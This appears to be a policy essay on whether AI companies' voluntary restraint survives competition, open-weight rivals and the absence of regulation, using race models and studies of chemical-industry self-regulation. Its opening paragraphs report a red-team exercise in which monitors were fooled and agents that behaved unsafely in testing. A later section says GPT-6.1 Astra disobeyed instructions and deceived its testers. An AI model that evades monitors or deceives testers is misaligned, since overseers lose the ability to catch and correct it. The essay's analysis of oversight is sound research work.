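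OpenAI replies in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company knew how to detect the problem but did not have the same protection in place for the test. It has since promised stronger barriers around its research systems and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Its pauses in August also covered internal work, so companies do not restrain themselves only at the point of sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment and explains in detail how the company monitors internal use.

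Outsiders have begun to test such measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they use internally, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost at once, so METR thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only while models write out their plans where monitors can read them, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely to do this than its predecessor.

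## Whether restraint lasts when rivals press ahead

The delays of 2026 were too short to show much about what a developer would do if waiting meant losing to a competitor. Game theory gives a reason to expect that it would stop waiting, and the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic both include a version of that reasoning. Yet both companies paused work in the summer of 2026 while competing closely with each other, which the simplest version of the theory would not predict.

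### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.

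A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.9 and developer B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each values a safe win by the other at half of its own. If A takes full precautions, its score (capability minus safety level) is −0.1. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it almost a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. Letting A win safely is worth only 0.5 to B, so B cuts its precautions and wins. To prevent this, A has to lower its own safety level to 0.6, where B no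 longer gains by competing. B would then need a safety level below 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.3 (a 60% chance of an outcome B values at 0.5). A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

More generally, if A is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, B can win only by going below s − Δ. B gains from doing so if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. A therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead in the example shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk of disaster would rise from 40% to 80%, although B would still never build anything. A developer with a comfortable lead can be careful and still win, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a rival close behind.

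More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
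| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams add risk because they shrink the leader's expected lead, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and they are less likely to win against a larger field.

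The table also shows that information can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a particular reason to take risks. But when µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. The possible increase in danger is a potential objection to laws that would make companies publish how capable their unreleased models are. The objection does not extend to publishing safeguards, because Armstrong and colleagues vary only what teams know about capability.

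The danger in the model depends heavily on how much being first matters. Real AI companies often release similar systems within weeks of each other, and the slower company can still sell its product. That should lower enmity, and if enmity in the example were 0.3 or less, A would take full precautions. But company leaders who expect the first very powerful AI to transform the world may see the race much as it is in the model.

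The model also has no customers, courts or employees to punish a careless developer, and safety work in it always slows development, though in reality some of it may make a product better. These assumptions probably make the race look more dangerous than it is. On the other hand, every team in the model knows exactly how risky its AI is, while a real company might cut precautions without realising how much danger it was adding.

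### Google's delayed releases

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT appeared. It demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the general public. A year later, its researchers described Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They declined to release the code or a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and the biased and offensive material in its training data.

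Other companies then released similar products. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. OpenAI ended the waiting list for its own generator, DALL-E 2, in September and launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and in March began letting users in the United States and Britain try it. Bard at first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so Google was releasing much the same technology it had held back.

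The timing strongly suggests that competition ended Google's restraint, but safety was probably not Google's only reason for waiting. A chatbot that invented facts could have damaged the reputation of Google's search engine, and once ChatGPT threatened that same business, waiting became the greater commercial risk. The dangers were also modest compared with those of 2026, and Google might have waited longer to release a model that could break into computer systems.

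### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which covers its rules for dangerous capabilities, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

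Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

The conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but the one about overall risk may be easy to meet. Once a competitor has released a dangerous system, a second one like it may add little to the overall risk. If every developer followed the same rule, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions. According to Axios, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

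### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further and dropped a promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy also stated that if a model in training reached a level of capability that required stronger security than the company had in place, "we will pause training" until the security was ready.

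A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) said that if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that the original 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic widened the exception in the second version.

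The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the more demanding industry recommendations, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations:

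- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. The promise about a lead closely resembles the race model's result that a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

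Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

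Some readers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if somebody else released one first. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. A defender of the change replied that such commitments had always been meant to build support for regulation, and that proposals for them had discussed escape clauses from early on.

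Williams and Freund at first criticised Anthropic's policy change but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

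Although it gave up a promise to pause, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought that appropriate. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its promises do not cover. It did pause some training that summer. Still, a company known for its caution decided that it could not promise to hold back if a careless rival pressed ahead, which makes it hard to rely on its restraint in that situation.

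### GPT-5.5 and Mythos

Competition may also have limited what Anthropic could achieve by restricting Mythos Preview, because OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.5, which David Sacks thought was about equally capable, within about three weeks. According to Hyperdimensional, Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, had argued that AI had a "cyber" problem and not a "Mythos" problem, meaning that other developers would soon have models with the same skills.

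It is less clear that competition caused OpenAI to release GPT-5.5 so widely. OpenAI may have thought that the model was safe enough, or that defenders would benefit more than attackers. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company is cutting precautions to win a race or honestly sees less danger, because both can lead to the same decision.

Anthropic's response is evidence against the race model. It kept Mythos restricted for more than a month after GPT-5.5 became available, and then released only Fable, whose guardrails many users found far too strict. A developer that cared only about keeping up would probably have dropped the restriction at once. But Anthropic could still sell its other models, so its response shows that it would give up some sales, but not whether it would accept falling behind for long.

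### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence that restraint can survive competition. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival was publicly saying it had no need to, and while both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had also paused some training without disclosing it at the time, so each company seems to have held back some work without public assurance that the other was doing the same.

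Competition may even have encouraged OpenAI to pause, because AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers. Axios reported that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said that even more researchers would have left without a pause. The race model leaves out this pressure, since in it being careful only slows a team down and a good reputation brings no benefit.

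The pause was limited, though. While its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, and it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It may also have been far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. Less than a week after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios. If OpenAI knew in August that it was well ahead, the race model would also predict some caution.

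OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though it had planned to launch the model in October, and took seven weeks to release a replacement. This counts in the companies' favour, because the product was almost ready. But the model disobeyed instructions and deceived its testers, so it might have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people, when a competitor was already selling something similar. Freedman told Axios that how long the companies' efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

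### The calls for a slowdown

In September the companies' leaders began to ask for industry-wide restraint. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of three rival companies, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, backed him.

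Competitors trapped in a race would have good reason to ask for a slowdown, so rival chief executives agreeing to one does not show that restraint has overcome competition. In the earlier example, A has a 60% chance of success, worth 0.6 to it, and B's share is worth 0.3. If a binding rule made both take full precautions, A would still win, but its result would be worth 1 and B's would be worth 0.5. Both would be better off, so both should want the rule. But neither would be wise to follow it alone, because once A took full precautions, B could get almost 0.7 by cutting its own.

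The September calls are therefore poor evidence that companies will hold back without a rule. They fit better with Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise, and with Amodei's later proposal for a law that would slow every frontier company. A less generous reading is that "we can't slow down alone" is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down. The August pauses show that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down for at least a few weeks. On either reading, the companies have not offered to make a long, costly pause on their own.

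A binding rule would also have to cover everyone who could overtake the companies that obeyed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause for this reason the week Pachocki's warning was in the news: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

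## Developers outside the restraint: open weights and foreign labs

Bessent was rejecting a pause by the American industry, but his objection also applies to a single company that withholds a single model. If other developers are only months behind, the company only delays the capability. Voluntary restraint can make mandatory review unnecessary only if it covers every developer that matters, but by the autumn of 2026 at least one Chinese company had published the weights of a model that could write working attacks on widely used software.

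### What withholding can buy

Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model on 1 January, and another developer, working independently, will publish the weights of an equally capable one on 1 May. If the company gives its model only to selected defenders until 1 March and then sells a guarded version, the defenders get two months with a tool that attackers lack. For two more months, attackers have to get around the company's safeguards. After 1 May they can download the other model, so withholding the first one any longer would do little good. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the most time a company can gain by withholding a capability.

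A competitor can use up some of that time much sooner by selling a similar model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. But the loss is smaller than with open weights, because OpenAI could still ban customers or withdraw the model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The most recent measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the developer published the open-weight model's weights. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind proprietary models.

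Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its own index to average the lag since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gives models the same tests, combines the scores using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty, and finds the earlier American model with the closest result. CAISI (2026) assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a June model from another Chinese company.

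Two other estimates cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index of hacking ability to estimate how far GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trails the frontier.

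| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
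| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | Just over 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, sometimes by accident if its questions end up in the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written.

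Restraint can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Raschka counted only models that the public could use, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic withholds its best model, a comparison like this leaves it out.

For a hacking capability, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the time available. It may be shrinking, since AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Mythos case roughly fits, since Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and published the weights after a short delay. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Barry's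 estimate also gives some reason for caution, because Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos six or seven months before August. GLM-5.3 may therefore have had the same kind of skill at a lower level.

Anthropic's partners used the temporary restriction to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a substantial benefit, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair, and attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

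Withholding a model might also slow developers who are trying to catch up. In July, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was far behind the leading American models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, might explain this. A developer that relies on distillation can't copy a skill that the public version of a model refuses to show. If distillation is common, these developers could take longer to match a withheld capability than to match general ability.

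### Moonshot's cut

Kimi K3 was already a worrying model to release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that in one of ten tries it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It did worse at exploiting flaws in a browser component, never gaining full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the best models did so 20 times on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

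Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company then used its own test of attacks on real software flaws to compare this model with a version trained with the material. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version trained without it solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot published the weights of the version trained without the material on 4 November.

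This was voluntary restraint by a Chinese company, and it suits open weights. Users can often remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, but to add knowledge it never acquired, they would have to train it further on hacking material, which takes more skill and money. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) thought Moonshot's account of the cut was unusually frank for a launch announcement.

The cut was small, however. It removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or about a sixth. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, already scored 85.7%, so the cut took K3.1 Pro from just above that score to just below it. This reasoning resembles OpenAI's clause about competitors and has the same weakness, because a company that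 only matches a careless rival can still publish a very dangerous model.

Z.ai showed restraint with GLM-5.3 by delaying its release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company let vetted security partners test the model for two weeks before it published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. This resembled Project Glasswing, but it was much shorter and ended in a release that can't be reversed. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's guarded models.

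Open weights help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who could deploy a new model during an attack and most hospitals do not.

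### Alibaba's closed flagship

In mid-November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that the company did not release the weights, which some might be tempted to count as a case of restraint.

Commercial motives are the more likely explanation. Epoch AI's data list an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, as available only through Alibaba's own service in September 2025, seven months before Mythos raised public concern about hacking. That same year, Alibaba published the weights of a smaller model in the series. A company that sells computing services has an obvious reason to give away its smaller models and charge for the best one.

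Alibaba can still withdraw Qwen4-Max because it kept the weights private, whatever its motive. But if the motive was commercial, the company might publish them once that made better business sense. Its decision to keep them private is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with a dangerous model.

### What China requires before release

China already has a form of mandatory review. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a public chatbot needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches, so Chinese officials have come closer than American officials to having the power to block a release.

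The review mainly addresses a different danger. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. The Interim Measures also exempt technology that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they seem to do little to restrict publishing weights for foreigners to download. They did not require Moonshot to remove hacking material from its training data. A country can have compulsory review and still depend on voluntary restraint for dangers that reviewers don't look for.

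### The British objection

National regulation, like voluntary restraint, is limited by how quickly developers outside its reach catch up. If an American agency blocked a model for a year and a Chinese developer published an equivalent after five months, the block would protect the public for five months at most and would mainly hold back an American company for the other seven.

In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the UK's Business Secretary, objected that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it alone made testing compulsory. Britain relies heavily on models from American companies, which might decide the British market didn't justify the effort of complying. Hospitals and banks would then lose tools that could help defend them, while criminals could still download an open-weight model or attack from abroad.

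Developers have withheld products from places with stricter rules before. Google opened Bard to users in more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the European Union until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next image-capable models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Reynolds's worry is therefore realistic, but Bard's delay lasted only two months, and companies have more reason to satisfy the EU's rules because its market is several times larger than Britain's. The European Commission can also restrict a model on that market wherever its developer is based, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

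A government could control computing hardware instead. Just Security called chips the most promising way to control frontier AI, because few companies make them and few cloud providers rent them out. It proposed that governments license training runs above a certain size and require a risk assessment for access to the chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so an American licence would cover most of the world's supply.

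The models that worry Washington most come from developers outside the restraint. Constantin reported that the White House has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, Moonshot evaded the existing export controls, and better enforcement might leave it further behind the frontier. If it is false, developers can get within a few months of the frontier on hardware that the controls allow. Just Security cited a warning from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that such controls only delay progress.

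An international agreement would answer Reynolds's objection most directly, because a developer could not avoid testing by leaving one country. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks. China and the United States, where the leading developers are based, both belong to the G20. Neither signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security earlier in November, even though it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web.

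### Smaller American developers

Voluntary arrangements also leave out domestic developers. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing where the White House presented its testing framework. The framework reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

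Smaller developers could gain or lose from voluntary testing. One that is trying to catch up faces fewer obstacles if the government doesn't test its models. But companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". If a startup has never had the chance to join a voluntary scheme, the public has no more assurance about its models than if it had refused.

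The framework's omission of open-weight models is the larger gap in protection. Early testing matters most for these models because, if testing comes late, a company can still repair or withdraw a closed model but not weights that others have already downloaded.

### Whom a domestic mandate would reach

An American law could bind every developer in the United States, including those that have promised nothing. Amazon, for example, did not sign the September accord, and on 1 December it published the weights of Ergo, which matched a model that Anthropic had released less than six months earlier. The law could require outside tests before such a release. It could also cover startups if its threshold did not exclude them. A threshold based on training cost would miss a small company that cheaply trained somebody else's open-weight model to be more dangerous.

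The law could also cover foreign companies when they do business in the United States. Alibaba would have to submit Qwen4-Max for review before selling access to Americans, and Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host a foreign open-weight model that had not passed. This would protect ordinary customers from unsafe products, but it would do much less to stop an attacker, who could download the weights and run them on private or foreign computers.

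Neither an American mandate nor the restraint of American companies could stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights, or a foreign military from building a model for its own use. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems, and one careless developer would be enough to release a dangerous capability. No American law could have compelled Moonshot to make its cut to K3.1 Pro. The public's protection from developers like these depends on their own restraint, Chinese law and how many chips they can get.

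## Whether restraint depends on the threat of law

The US government can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic much more easily than Moonshot, and for much of 2026 the two companies held back models while officials and legislators considered new rules. If they did so partly to avoid those rules, the threat of law helped cause their restraint. A government that cited the restraint as a reason to drop the threat would then be removing one of its causes.

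The companies' stated motives can't show whether their restraint depends on the threat of law, because a firm trying to head off a law has good reason to say it is acting on principle. Economists have studied the same problem in older industries, where they can compare many firms over many years.

### How restraint can head off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that restrain themselves to pre-empt regulation. The firms move first and choose how much to do voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise and push for a law, which takes time and money. In a simplified version of the model, the public stays at home if

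B(law) − B(voluntary) ≤ k

where B(law) is the benefit the public would get from the law, B(voluntary) is the benefit it already gets from the firms' restraint, and k is the cost of a campaign.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. The firms can prevent the campaign by offering restraint worth 70, and they have no reason to offer more. If the cost of campaigning falls to 10, they have to offer 90. If it rises above 100, nobody will campaign and the firms need not do anything. In this model, the firms' restraint depends entirely on the threat of law.

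The restraint still has value. With a campaign cost of 30, the public ends up with 70 whether it wins a law or accepts the voluntary offer, and the firms save the cost of lobbying and of the stricter standard. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation of this kind leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, counting the costs of influencing policy. A supporter of voluntary restraint can therefore accept that companies are trying to avoid regulation and still think the public gets a good deal.

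Accepting voluntary restraint from AI companies in place of a law is a good deal only if the public can tell how much restraint it is getting and the companies can't withdraw it once the campaign for a law ends. If people greatly overestimate what the companies are offering, they will give up a campaign they should have continued. Withdrawal is also a greater risk with AI. A chemical company that has rebuilt a plant to pollute less will probably keep it that way, but an AI company can quickly rewrite a safety policy.

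Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was rising, and found that firms responded by cutting their releases. The measure is imperfect because members of conservation groups are also customers, neighbours and employees, and firms may have been responding to them directly rather than to the laws they might demand.

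### Responsible Care and pollution

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a good test of what firms do when they feel threatened but face no penalty for breaking their promises. The industry's trade association started it in 1989, after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no pollution targets, each company assessed its own progress, and for years the association expelled nobody for falling short.

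King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with those of facilities of the same size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year.

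Compared with the years before the programme, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990, while members sped up by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn critics' attention away from members and towards non-members. They were cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with itself over time. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data to draw on.

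Companies choose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. If firms that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and membership would also cover Dow's plant in Louisiana. The New Jersey pressure would not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

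Their final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions at a typical plant.

In the model, firms under threat offer real restraint. The chemical companies seem to have offered a code of conduct instead, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. The members wanted to protect their shared reputation, and apparently did so without reducing pollution any faster.

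### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists who found that the programme increased pollution also found that it prevented accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method, which matched each member's plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. The two estimates are too far apart to give much confidence in the size of the effect, but both suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

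The contrast probably arises because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms people downwind. Self-regulation without penalties may work well when a firm's carelessness hurts the firm itself. GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the accidents because its faults would have annoyed OpenAI's own customers. A model that mainly endangers people who aren't customers is more like the pollution, and companies may need more outside pressure to hold it back.

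In 2005 the chemical association began requiring members to hire outside certifiers. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compares how accidents then changed at members' and non-members' facilities. Using 10,315 observations of 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, it finds no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. If the programme had already prevented most avoidable accidents, certifiers would have had little left to improve. Still, the result is discouraging for the White House accord of September 2026, which also relies on outside auditors without giving anyone the power to punish a company that fails an audit.

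King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes evaluate members clearly and impartially, but also use the threat of government regulation, or pressure from campaign groups, to discipline members who fall short. On this account, certification disappointed because it only evaluated members.

### Inspection and explicit threats

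Regular government inspections and threats of punishment may affect companies differently. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their word.

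These results suggest that a bigger threat doesn't always produce more restraint. A company may do only the minimum if it makes a promise just to escape punishment, and may take the promise more seriously if it makes it freely, especially if an inspector will visit anyway. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

All the facilities in their study were already subject to a mandatory law, and so were the chemical plants. Since 1987, a federal programme called the Toxics Release Inventory had required plants to report their emissions every year, and without those reports researchers could not have discovered that Responsible Care had failed to reduce pollution. No AI company has to publish anything comparable about the models it decides to release, so a similar failure of self-regulation could go unnoticed for much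 longer.

### The nuclear operators' institute

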